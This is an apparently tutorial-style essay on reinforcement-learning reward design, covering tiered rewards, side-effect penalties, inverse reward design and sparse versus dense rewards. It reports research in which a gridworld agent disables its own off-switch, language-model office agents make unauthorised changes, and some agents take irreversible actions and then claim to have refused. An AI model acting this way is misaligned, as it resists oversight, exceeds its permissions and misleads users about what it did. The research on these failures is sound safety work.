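The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever, which is −10 when γ = 0.9 and the background reward is −1. Reaching the goal must therefore be worth more than −10, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less than −10.

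Rewards that look sensible can break this rule. Suppose lava gives −5, the background gives −1 and the goal gives 0. A robot that must take ten background steps to reach the goal gets a return of about −6.5, so it does better by stepping into nearby lava for −5. If the background instead gives 0.5 and the goal gives 1, wandering forever is worth 5, so the robot has no reason to finish.

Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 random reward functions on a small grid with lava. All of them gave lava the lowest reward and the goal the highest, yet 90.5% led to a dominated policy. Ranking the states correctly is therefore far from enough to rule out a dominated policy. The 90.5% figure doesn't estimate how often designers fail, because people don't choose numbers at random.

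If the rule holds, the policy with the highest return is always Pareto-optimal. The designer only needs to know which states belong to which group, not how likely each action is to succeed.

However, the guarantee doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy the agent will choose. In the driving example, rewards of 10 for arriving, 0 for waiting and −50 for a crash are tiered because −50 < 0 < 10. They are still tiered if the crash reward is −99,990, but the highest acceptable crash risk falls from almost one in six to about one in 10,000. Tiers can prevent some serious design mistakes, but the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

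Zhou and colleagues also allow more than three tiers, for instance to reward progress through subgoals. All rewards are then zero or negative, and each must be less than 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above. With γ = 0.9, six tiers could have rewards of 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. With γ = 0.99, the lowest reward would be about −10 million.

One step in a lower tier is therefore worse than staying in the tier above forever. Zhou and colleagues compare the resulting behaviour to a ratchet, because the agent moves up as fast as it can and avoids slipping back. This suits a task such as collecting flags in order, where the agent never loses a flag.

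A tiered reward can fail badly if the agent has to go back to make progress. Suppose the tiers depend on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the robot has to move away from the goal to get around a wall. If the reward is −0.1 in the nearer tier and −1.1 in the farther one, waiting at the wall forever has a return of −1, while a single step back gives −1.1. The robot will therefore wait at the wall even if the goal is only two steps away by the longer route.

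In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, tiers also made learning faster. On a grid where the agent had to collect four flags before reaching the goal, it learned faster with six tiers than with −1 per step and 1 at the goal. But in a grid with four rooms, learning slowed when there were more than five tiers. They think this is because they had scaled all rewards to between −1 and 0, which left the top tiers almost impossible to tell apart.

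### How well do people write rewards?

These methods assume that writing rewards is hard for people without training. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this by comparing rewards with goals, which it defines as lists of facts that should be true at the end of a task. Both were used to describe the behaviour of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a battery-powered car picking up a passenger. Each task had six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness.

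The researchers recruited 30 people online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen of them watched a video of each task and tried to specify the behaviour it showed, once as a goal and once as a table of scores for taking certain actions when certain facts were true. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list and calculated the best behaviour under each table to see whether it matched the video.

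Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions, and about a fifth of the correct reward functions also allowed other behaviour. The usual mistake with goals was to include something that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end.

The claim that people are equally good at specifying goals and reward functions comes from two follow-up studies. In one, five new participants saw videos that highlighted when facts stopped being true, and they got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions right. In the other, 15 participants specified only the suitcase task and gave scores only to facts, not actions. Two thirds of the goals and two thirds of the reward functions were correct. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two methods in either direction.

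The remaining 15 participants in the main study did the reverse task. They read a goal or a table of rewards and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, so reading a reward function seems much easier than writing one, at least in tasks this simple.

Specifying goals still took clearly less effort. Writing rewards took about 80% longer, and participants rated its workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Of those who did the writing task, 87% found goals easier to specify. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

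The non-experts were as good with rewards as with goals, but they weren't good at either, and a third to a half of their reward functions were wrong. Experts also struggled with rewards in Booth and colleagues' study of Hungry Thirsty. When food and water were 15 steps apart, 53% of the experts' reward functions had best policies that performed the task poorly.

The experts' task was also harder. The non-experts were shown a single run and needed a reward function that reproduced it, while the experts had to find rewards that would produce good behaviour from any state, under random thirst and over 200 steps. Rani and colleagues also chose tasks in which the agent couldn't get stuck in loops, which rules out one of the most common ways for small rewards to add up to the wrong total.

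According to Knox, 83% of the experts used rewards to rank the states by desirability. One of these experts gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both.

When the food is 15 steps from the water, these numbers fail in the same way as the alternative reward in the first section. By a rough calculation, an agent that stays at the water and never eats gets a return of about 37, while one that heads for the food and turns back whenever it gets thirsty gets about −38. Adding up the rewards for these two imagined runs would have shown the mistake before any training.

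## What reward should goal-irrelevant outcomes receive?

The expert in the last example gave the agent 0.3 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, although the goal is only to avoid hunger. Every reward function assigns some number to outcomes like this one, which don't in themselves make a run better or worse. Two runs that differ only in ways the designer doesn't care about should have the same return.

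The rule applies to returns, not single rewards, which matters when runs vary in length. It also assumes that the designer has considered the outcome and decided that it doesn't matter, and this assumption is often false.

### The same number on every step

Adding a constant *c* to the reward for every step raises the undiscounted return of a *T*-step run by *cT*. Every run of Hungry Thirsty lasts 200 steps, so every return rises by 200*c* and the ranking of runs stays the same. The rewards [1, 1, 2, 2] therefore describe the same task as [0, 0, 1, 1]. Knox points out that constants are also harmless in tasks that never end, where the discounted return rises by *c*/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. They can change the ranking in typical tasks with a goal or a failure state, because the agent's choices affect how long the run lasts.

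For example, a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal 15 steps away. It can also fall into a hole three steps away, which ends the run with a reward of 0. The table shows the undiscounted returns for reaching the goal, falling into the hole, and wandering until the 100-step limit, with different constants.

| Added to every step | Reach the goal | Fall into the hole | Wander for 100 steps |
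|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −50 |
| −1 | −5 | −3 | −100 |
| +1 | 25 | 3 | 100 |

With a reward of −1 per step, falling into the hole returns −3 and succeeding returns −5. The best policy is therefore to fall into the hole as quickly as possible, and a better learning algorithm would only learn that policy more reliably.

A reward of −1 per step worked well for the robot on the three-by-three grid because reaching the goal was the only way to end the run. The hole also ends the run, so the robot can save time by entering it. If the designer cares about time, a penalty of *p* per step still gives success a higher total reward than failure as long as 10 − 15*p* > −3*p*, so *p* must be below about 0.83. If the goal were 103 steps away, *p* would have to be below 0.1, so a penalty that works on a small map can fail on a larger one.

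Changing the reward for failure is safer. If the hole gives −97, a robot that falls in after three steps has a return of −100, the same as one that never arrives. This has the same effect as continuing to give −1 per step until the time limit. If the designer doesn't care about time, the −1 per step shouldn't be there.

Positive constants cause the opposite problem. A designer might give a walking robot 1 for every step on which it stays upright. This *survival bonus* is a task reward if the goal is to stay upright, but if the goal is to cross a room and the run ends on arrival, arriving stops the bonus. In the last row of the table, the return is 100 for wandering and only 25 for reaching the goal. A penalty for falling would discourage falls without rewarding delay.

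A training program may also stop a run at a time limit, before it reaches a terminal state, just to start a new one. In that case, Knox recommends that the learning algorithm add its discounted estimate of the return still to come. Suppose the robot gets −1 per step, the goal is 30 steps away and the program stops every run after 20 steps. If the algorithm counts the rest of the run as 0, walking towards the goal and standing still both appear to have a return of −20, so the robot gets no incentive to walk.

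If the time limit is part of the task, as in Hungry Thirsty, it is correct to count the reward after the last step as 0. However, the best action may then depend on how much time is left, so strictly speaking, the state should include the time remaining. For example, a thirsty agent with two steps left gains nothing by heading for distant water.

### Steps on the way to the goal

In Hungry Thirsty, the best policy under the task reward includes drinking, even though drinking itself earns no reward, because an agent that never drinks soon can't eat. The designer therefore doesn't need to reward drinking separately.

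The explanation is the *value function*, *V*(*s*), which gives the highest expected return that the agent can get from state *s*:

$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(s') \,\big]$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a*, *s*′ is the next state, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. Drinking adds nothing to the first term but increases the second, because the agent can expect a higher return when it isn't thirsty.

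The value of drinking depends on the layout, so a fixed bonus for drinking would not match it everywhere. A thirsty agent that never drinks will never eat again. If it drinks and walks to food three steps away, it can still eat on arrival about 73% of the time, and it can then eat ten meals on average before thirst returns. The first trip alone is therefore worth about seven steps without hunger, ignoring discounting and the end of the run. With food nine steps away, it is worth about four.

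Q-learning, for instance, can learn this value one step at a time. It keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The agent's first meal raises the estimate for eating. Later visits raise the estimates for the moves that lead to the food, and eventually the estimate for drinking.

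A bonus for drinking could also keep the agent at the water, as the alternative reward in the first section did. Some ways of rewarding subgoals leave the best policy unchanged, but a plain bonus might not.

To tell whether an outcome matters in itself or is only a means to the goal, the designer can ask whether they would still care about it if the agent achieved the goal equally well without it. Nobody would mind if the agent in Hungry Thirsty ate just as often without drinking, so drinking is only a means. If the water cost money, its price would matter in itself and should be in the reward.

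### Rewards the agent cannot influence

Some parts of a reward measure outcomes that the designer cares about but the agent can't change. For example, a car that minimises its commuting time loses minutes to traffic on every route. These *exogenous* rewards don't help the agent choose between actions, but they make the return vary from run to run.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, show when a designer can remove them. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its own current value, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Suppose the reward is the sum of one part that depends only on such variables and another part that may depend on everything. The value function then splits in the same way:

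$$V(e,x) = V_{exo}(x) + V_{end}(e,x)$$

Here *x* stands for the exogenous variables and *e* for the rest of the state. The first term is the same for every policy, so any policy that is best for the second term is also best for the full reward. The argument is the same as for constants, except that the amount added now varies by chance. A similar condition applies, because the proof assumes that runs have a fixed number of steps. If the agent could end a run early, it could choose how much of the exogenous reward to collect.

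The agent still has to observe the traffic, because a jam on one road can change which route is best. The designer can leave out only the delay that is the same on every route.

Removing this delay helps because a return with higher variance takes more runs to estimate reliably. Suppose the commuting time has a standard deviation of 10 minutes from luck with traffic and 1 minute from everything else. If the two are independent, the variance of the full return is 100 + 1 = 101. Dietterich and colleagues' bound on the number of runs is then 101 times as high with the traffic delay as without it.

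They tested the idea on a simulated mobile phone network, built from five days of data from 105 cells. The agent chose the signal strength at which phones could switch to another frequency band, and its reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. This percentage depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which the agent doesn't control. Two algorithms looked for exogenous patterns in the data, predicted the reward from them, and trained the agent on the part of the reward they couldn't predict. With this reward, learning converged after 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement, and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

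Removing exogenous reward can also slow learning. If this part tends to be high when the rest is low, the two partly cancel, and their sum varies less than the remaining part would alone. The bound on the number of runs falls only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_{exo}) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_{exo}, G_{end})$$

where the two *G*s are the returns from each part. Dietterich and colleagues built a problem that breaks this condition, with 0.235 on the left and 0.388 on the right. An agent that received only the true non-exogenous part did learn more slowly than one with the full reward.

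In practice, the greater risk is misjudging what the agent can influence. If poor service drives customers off the network, the number of users isn't exogenous, and removing its effect on the reward would change the task. The designer should also use the full reward to report results, since users experience every dropped video, not just those the agent could have prevented.

### Outcomes the designer forgot

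The rule works for outcomes that the designer has thought about. But an outcome that nobody thought about also gets a reward of 0, so the learning algorithm treats it the same as one the designer judged irrelevant. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If each step gives a reward of -1, breaking the vase gives 0, and the detour takes two extra steps, the agent's return is 2 higher when it breaks the vase than when it goes around it.

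*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) warns that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes this passage to explain why an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny gain.

A designer who remembers the vase can set a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it, but nobody can list everything an agent might damage in an unfamiliar building. Researchers have therefore looked for general ways to handle what the designer left out.

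### Penalising lost options

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward when the agent makes parts of the world unreachable. Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the agent's current state *s*ₜ with a baseline state *s*′ₜ, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

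*R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can reach state *s* from state *x*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty *d* is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| states, with gains counted as zero. The agent receives the task reward minus β*d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can ever reach the state. Suppose a world consists of the robot's position and one vase, which is either intact or broken. Breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable, so *d* = 0.5. With β = 10, the penalty is 5, while the shortcut saves only 2, so the agent goes around the vase. If the task is to make an omelette, breaking an egg may also bring a penalty of 5, but a reward of 50 for the omelette outweighs it. The agent therefore avoids permanent changes unless the task reward outweighs the penalty.

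The baseline was difficult to choose. Penalizing differences from the starting state also penalizes the agent for changes that other people cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted solved this problem but caused another. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent and so an intact vase counted as a difference from the baseline.

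The baseline that worked best is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The method compares how the world would develop from that state with how it would develop after the action, which lets it detect delayed damage. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the unwanted behaviour in all three main gridworlds.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, looks at what else the agent could achieve. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest return that the agent could get under extra reward function *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent is trained on

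$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Random rewards can work because many goals depend on the same things. A robot that breaks a machine can no longer use it for any purpose, including the one the designer forgot to mention. In the experiments, five random reward functions were enough.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, each with a different side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in the first three. An agent with the new penalty and an accurate model of its environment avoided all five side effects. A version that learned without such a model still disabled the off-switch.

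Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, but it used the older baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. The choice of baseline and whether gains count may therefore matter more than whether the penalty measures reachable states or attainable rewards.

Penalising gains as well as losses matters for the off-switch. An agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more than one that does nothing, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage this. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), a later method, uses the newer baseline but penalises only negative changes, so by this argument it may have the same weakness. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can stop an agent from making improvements that people want.

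Both methods also have more general problems:

- **The strength of the penalty is hard to choose.** In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Ending the run removes every chance to earn the extra rewards, so the fraction equals 1 and the reward of 1 for reaching the goal becomes 1 − λ. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that performed best on a hidden measure that included the side effects. A designer who has forgotten the vase has no such measure. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which at least puts the early mistakes on the cautious side.
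- **Doing nothing isn't always safe.** If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car changes little, so the agent pays no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but someone would have to choose a suitable default for each task.
- **The calculations don't scale easily.** The exact version of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Attainable utility preservation avoids this, but it has to learn a separate set of values for each extra reward function.

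*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the second penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the extra rewards with scores from several overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength after each observed violation.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

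In one example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will travel over dirt and grass to a target. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. Later, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If the robot optimizes the reward function as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

*Inverse reward design* asks which true reward functions could have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that she probably chose a reward function that produces good behaviour on her own maps:

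$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{true return on the training map}]\big)$$

Here *w̃* is the written reward function, *w*\* is the true one, and the expectation is over the runs that *w̃* leads to. A larger β means more trust in Alice's skill. After this calculation, the robot is fairly sure about the reward for grass, because its route would have changed if Alice had chosen a different one. It is as unsure about the reward for lava as it was before, because every reward for lava produces the same behaviour on a map without any.

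The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected return would still take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward instead, so it treats lava as −10 and goes around.

Planning for the worst case brings back the problem of constants. Suppose one candidate reward function scores option A at 5 and option B at 3, and another scores A at 1 and B at 3. The worst case is 1 for A and 3 for B, so the robot chooses B. Now add 4 to both of the second candidate's scores. It still ranks B above A by the same margin, but the worst case is now 5 for A and 3 for B, so the robot switches to A. The method therefore needs a reference point for comparing candidates. In an initial test, the average behaviour on the training map worked best as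 the reference point.

In the main experiments, the robot trained on maps of dirt and grass and then crossed maps on which 5% of the squares were lava. With inverse reward design, the robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of ground. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

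One objection is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about new things. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and their method is slow in complex environments because it has to solve a planning problem many times.

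Krakovna and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the method assumes the reward function produces acceptable behavior in the training environment. If a vase stood in Alice's test area and her reward function led the robot through it, the method would treat this as evidence that she didn't mind. A penalty on lost options could still protect the vase. But such a penalty might not stop a robot from entering something new and harmful if doing so leaves its options open. The two approaches cover different omissions, and a designer could use both.

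### Side effects in recent language-model agents

All these experiments used small gridworlds. Newer tests measure how often language models cause side effects when using ordinary office software, but not whether the penalties above would help.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An agent might have to cancel one meeting in a series without cancelling the rest, or answer a customer without editing a linked ticket. A program checked separately whether the agent had achieved the goal and whether it had changed anything without permission. The agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

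Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models were supposed to ask what the user meant, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of these tasks. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test counted any change made without permission, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

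A reward based only on the goal would give the full reward to all of these runs. It would also miss large differences between models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly finds that knowing when not to act is largely independent of skill at the task. Some agents in its tests took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

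*Task Success Is Not Enough* treats every change as a violation unless the designer has listed it as permitted. This is practical for an office assistant, because the software records every change and someone can list the few that a request allows. It is impractical for a household robot, because almost everything the robot does moves air, dust and furniture, and no one could list all the changes to permit.

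## When is a sparse reward enough, and when is a dense one needed?

A task reward is often sparse if every outcome that doesn't matter to the goal gets the same reward. An untrained agent may then have nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance, as in Hungry Thirsty. Whether the designer needs a dense reward depends mostly on how often an untrained agent succeeds by chance and on what the designer can change besides the reward.

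### Measuring density

Many papers blame sparse rewards for slow learning, but few define them. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, treat the environment as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. Most arrows give the same base reward, usually 0. If *E* is the set of all arrows and *E*⁺ is the set of arrows that give more than the base reward, the *reward density* is

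$$D = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}$$

A reward is sparse if *D* is above 0 but far below 1. This definition sets no cut-off, so designers can use it to compare two tasks but not to decide whether either has a sparse reward.

The three-by-three grid has 22 possible moves between squares before the run ends, and two of them enter the goal. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere therefore has a density of 2/22, or about 0.09. If every step, including the last, gives −1, no move gives more than the base reward, so the density is 0 and the definition doesn't apply. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this an extreme form of sparse reward, because the agent can learn only from how long its runs last.

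A denser reward doesn't always make a task easier. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 possible moves, three of which led to the exit and earned a reward. They then blocked up to four of the unrewarded moves, which raised the density (the share of moves that are rewarded) from 3/101 to as much as 3/97. An agent moving at random for 200,000 steps on each version found the exit less often as the density rose. The density had risen only because there were fewer moves to count, and the blocked moves had been useful for getting out. The change was tiny, from 2.97% to 3.09%, so the experiment doesn't show that density never matters.

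### What an agent can find by chance

A sparse reward is more likely to be enough when the agent needs only a few lucky choices in a row to reach it. For example, suppose a lock opens after ten correct choices, with two options at each step, and any error ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random opens it once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. This takes about 2,046 steps, because most attempts end after a step or two. A 20-step lock takes about a million attempts, and a 30-step lock takes about a billion.

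If the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the lock and 0 for everything else, every failed attempt has the same return, so the agent can't tell that nine correct choices were better than none. If each correct choice earns 1 instead, an agent that remembers what worked needs at most eleven attempts, because it can make at most one error at each of the ten steps.

This dense reward is safe only because an error ends the run. Otherwise the agent could keep starting over to collect more reward, like the robot that got a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal.

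### Subgoals that earn nothing

The lock is difficult because every correct choice is necessary but only the last one is rewarded. Molinghen and Lenaerts call this *zero-incentive dynamics*. They define a *bottleneck* as a smallest set of arrows whose removal cuts every route from the start to the goal. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its arrows gives more than the base reward.

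Drinking plays this role for a thirsty agent in Hungry Thirsty. The agent can learn the value of drinking without a reward for it, but only after it has found its way from the water to the food and eaten.

Molinghen and Lenaerts studied this problem in a gridworld where coloured agents have to get past laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The reward is 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, −1 for a death, and 0 for getting past a laser.

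In one experiment, researchers trained five algorithms for 4 million steps on a map with four agents and three lasers. Two of the algorithms, MASER and HAVEN, look for useful subgoals by themselves, but they did no better than a simpler method already known to fail on this map. When the researchers added a reward for crossing each laser, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, MASER and HAVEN learned to complete the task.

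A later experiment, on a smaller map, delayed the extra reward by up to four steps. The agents did better the sooner the reward followed the crossing, even though its density stayed the same. This suggests that a designer who rewards a subgoal should do so immediately. The evidence comes from one family of gridworlds, though, and other algorithms may cope better with delays.

### A reward at the goal or a penalty per step

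There are two common ways to tell an agent to reach a goal as soon as possible. One gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gives −1 for every step until the goal. If the agent arrives on step *n* and γ is below 1, the two returns are

$$G_{goal} = \gamma^{\,n-1}, \qquad G_{step} = -\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma\, G_{goal} - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

The second return equals the first times a positive constant, plus another constant. The two reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same order, even when outcomes are random, as long as a run can end only by reaching the goal.

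Sparse and dense rewards can still differ enormously in how long an agent takes to learn from them. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) credits the first analysis of this difference to *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993). The 1993 analysis covers Q-learning in deterministic environments, with all value estimates starting at 0. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states if the agent is rewarded only at the goal, but if it is penalized at every step, learning time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

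Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the agent always takes the action with the highest one. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, a useless move earns 0 and leads to a state whose estimates are also 0, so the estimate for that move stays at 0. All actions remain tied, and the agent wanders until it reaches the goal by accident. If each move is penalized instead, the estimate for a move drops below 0 once the agent has tried it. Untried moves then have higher estimates, so the agent tries them systematically.

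Suppose errors on the lock send the agent back to the first step. Lengthening the lock from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the number of random attempts needed by about a thousand, but only roughly quadruples the bound for an agent that gets −1 per step.

The penalty helps because it makes every true return negative, so a starting estimate of 0 is optimistic and draws the agent to actions it hasn't tried. With the goal reward, a designer can get a similar effect by starting all estimates at 1, the most that any run can earn. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that changing either the reward or the starting estimates is enough to make these problems tractable. Starting estimates are a setting of the algorithm, so a designer can fix this kind of slow learning without changing the reward.

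These results are for agents that keep a separate estimate for each action in each state. Updating a neural network changes many estimates at once, so trying one action may also lower the estimates for actions the agent has never tried. The penalty's advantage could then be much smaller.

### Four robots with a penalty per step

Vasan and colleagues tested whether a reward of −1 per step is practical for robots. They first compared three reward functions on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm whose fingertip has to reach a target. They trained 30 agents with each reward function, using the same algorithm and hyperparameters.

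| Reward per step | When the run ends | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps | Fastest |
| 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps | Somewhat slower |
| −1 | When the fingertip is at the target and almost still | Slowest and most variable |

The agents trained with −1 per step learned most slowly but ended up with the best policies. They reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard version, which has a smaller target. They also stayed on the target longer. Even when the researchers scored all the agents with the distance-based reward, these agents did about as well as the ones trained on it in the easy version, and better in the hard version.

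This comparison doesn't isolate density, because the runs also end differently, and that may explain part of the difference. An agent that gets −1 per step has to learn to stop at the target, and the others struggled to do so. The comparison also includes only one distance-based reward on Reacher, and a better one might have closed the gap.

They then trained four real robots from camera images, with a reward of −1 per step. Two were arms (a UR5 and a Franka) and two were wheeled (a Create and a small Vector). Each had to move until a target filled a certain part of the camera image. All four learned the task from scratch, in about one to four and a half hours of robot experience per run. The researchers compared this with a dense reward only on the two arms, where the agents with −1 per step were marginally faster and stayed on the target longer. So on real robots, the evidence that sparse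 rewards lead to better final policies is limited to a small advantage on two similar tasks.

### Testing the untrained policy

Vasan and colleagues also offer a more widely useful result, a quick test to run before training. The designer lets the untrained policy act at random for 20,000 steps, which took about 13 to 33 minutes on their robots, and counts how often it reaches the goal. The paper suggests that ten times is enough for a sparse reward. Its algorithm learned from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate about one batch in eight contains a step that reaches the goal.

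The ten-step lock would narrowly miss the threshold of ten successes, since 20,000 random steps open it about 9.8 times on average. An eleven-step lock would open only about five times. The right threshold depends on the algorithm and its settings, so ten is only a starting point.

In simulation, agents learned better in settings where the untrained policy reached the goal more often. The robot results are weaker evidence for the test, because the researchers chose the setups so that they would reach the threshold. The robots' success suggests that ten hits are enough but doesn't show that a robot with two or three would fail.

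If a task fails the test, the designer can first try a different time limit. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the goal, but it can leave the agent stuck somewhere useless. The Franka arm reached its target about 13 times with limits of 3 or 6 seconds but only about 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds.

Vasan and colleagues keep the time limit separate from the goal, so the designer can tune it like a hyperparameter. When time runs out, the robot moves to a new position, but the target stays where it is and the agent's penalties continue to add up. If an agent loses 1 per step and 20 per reset, times out three times after 100 steps each, and then reaches the goal in 25 steps, its return is −385.

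### Learning from failed runs

Another way to keep a sparse reward is to learn more from each failure. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a method for this, *hindsight experience replay*, in 2017. Suppose a robot is supposed to push a puck to the edge of a table but leaves it in the middle. The run failed, but it would have succeeded if the middle had been the goal. The algorithm stores the run a second time with the middle as its goal and learns from both versions.

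The agent must receive the goal as an input, and the program must be able to recompute the reward for any goal. On the lock, an attempt that fails at the seventh step earns no reward but can still teach the agent how to reach that step. Vasan and colleagues note that the method suits tasks with many possible goals but has limited use when the agent learns from camera images.

Later methods can explore when given a single goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies one of these methods in mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Once the agent has found the goal, its representations of the states along the successful route become similar to its representation of the goal, and this similarity guides it back to the goal.

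### Which dense rewards speed up learning?

Adding rewards doesn't always help. Sowerby and colleagues randomly generated about 10 million reward functions for a small grid with lava. Only about 5,000 made the intended policy the best one, and even with those, how quickly an agent learned it varied widely.

Two quantities can explain the differences. The first is the *action gap*, which is how much higher the return is after the best action than after the second best. If the gap is small, a small error in the agent's estimates can make it choose the wrong action. The second is how far ahead the agent needs to plan. If the best policy would stay the same with a much lower discount factor, nearby rewards are enough to guide the agent.

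In a corridor of 60 states with γ = 0.95, the action gap is about 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal and about 0.0485 with a reward of −1 per step. The agent learned faster with the per-step penalty, as predicted. But the gap can't fully explain this, because multiplying the goal reward by 20 would make the two gaps about equal, and the agent would still have to find the goal by accident.

Their experiments with subgoals are more informative. They placed a subgoal at every third state of the corridor and gave a reward of −0.7 there, −1 at other states and 1 at the goal. The agent learned more slowly than without subgoals. This reward is confusing because moving forward gives −0.9 per step on average, while going back and forth between a subgoal and the next state gives −0.85. Far from the goal, the benefit of reaching it barely makes up for the difference. When the subgoal rewards instead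 rose towards the goal, the agent learned much faster than without subgoals.

Sowerby and colleagues found these rising rewards with a linear program that maximizes the action gap. The program requires the best policy and a model of how each action changes the state, which is why Zhou and colleagues call the approach impractical. A designer can still apply the general lesson by comparing, before training, the return from moving on with the return from staying near a subgoal.

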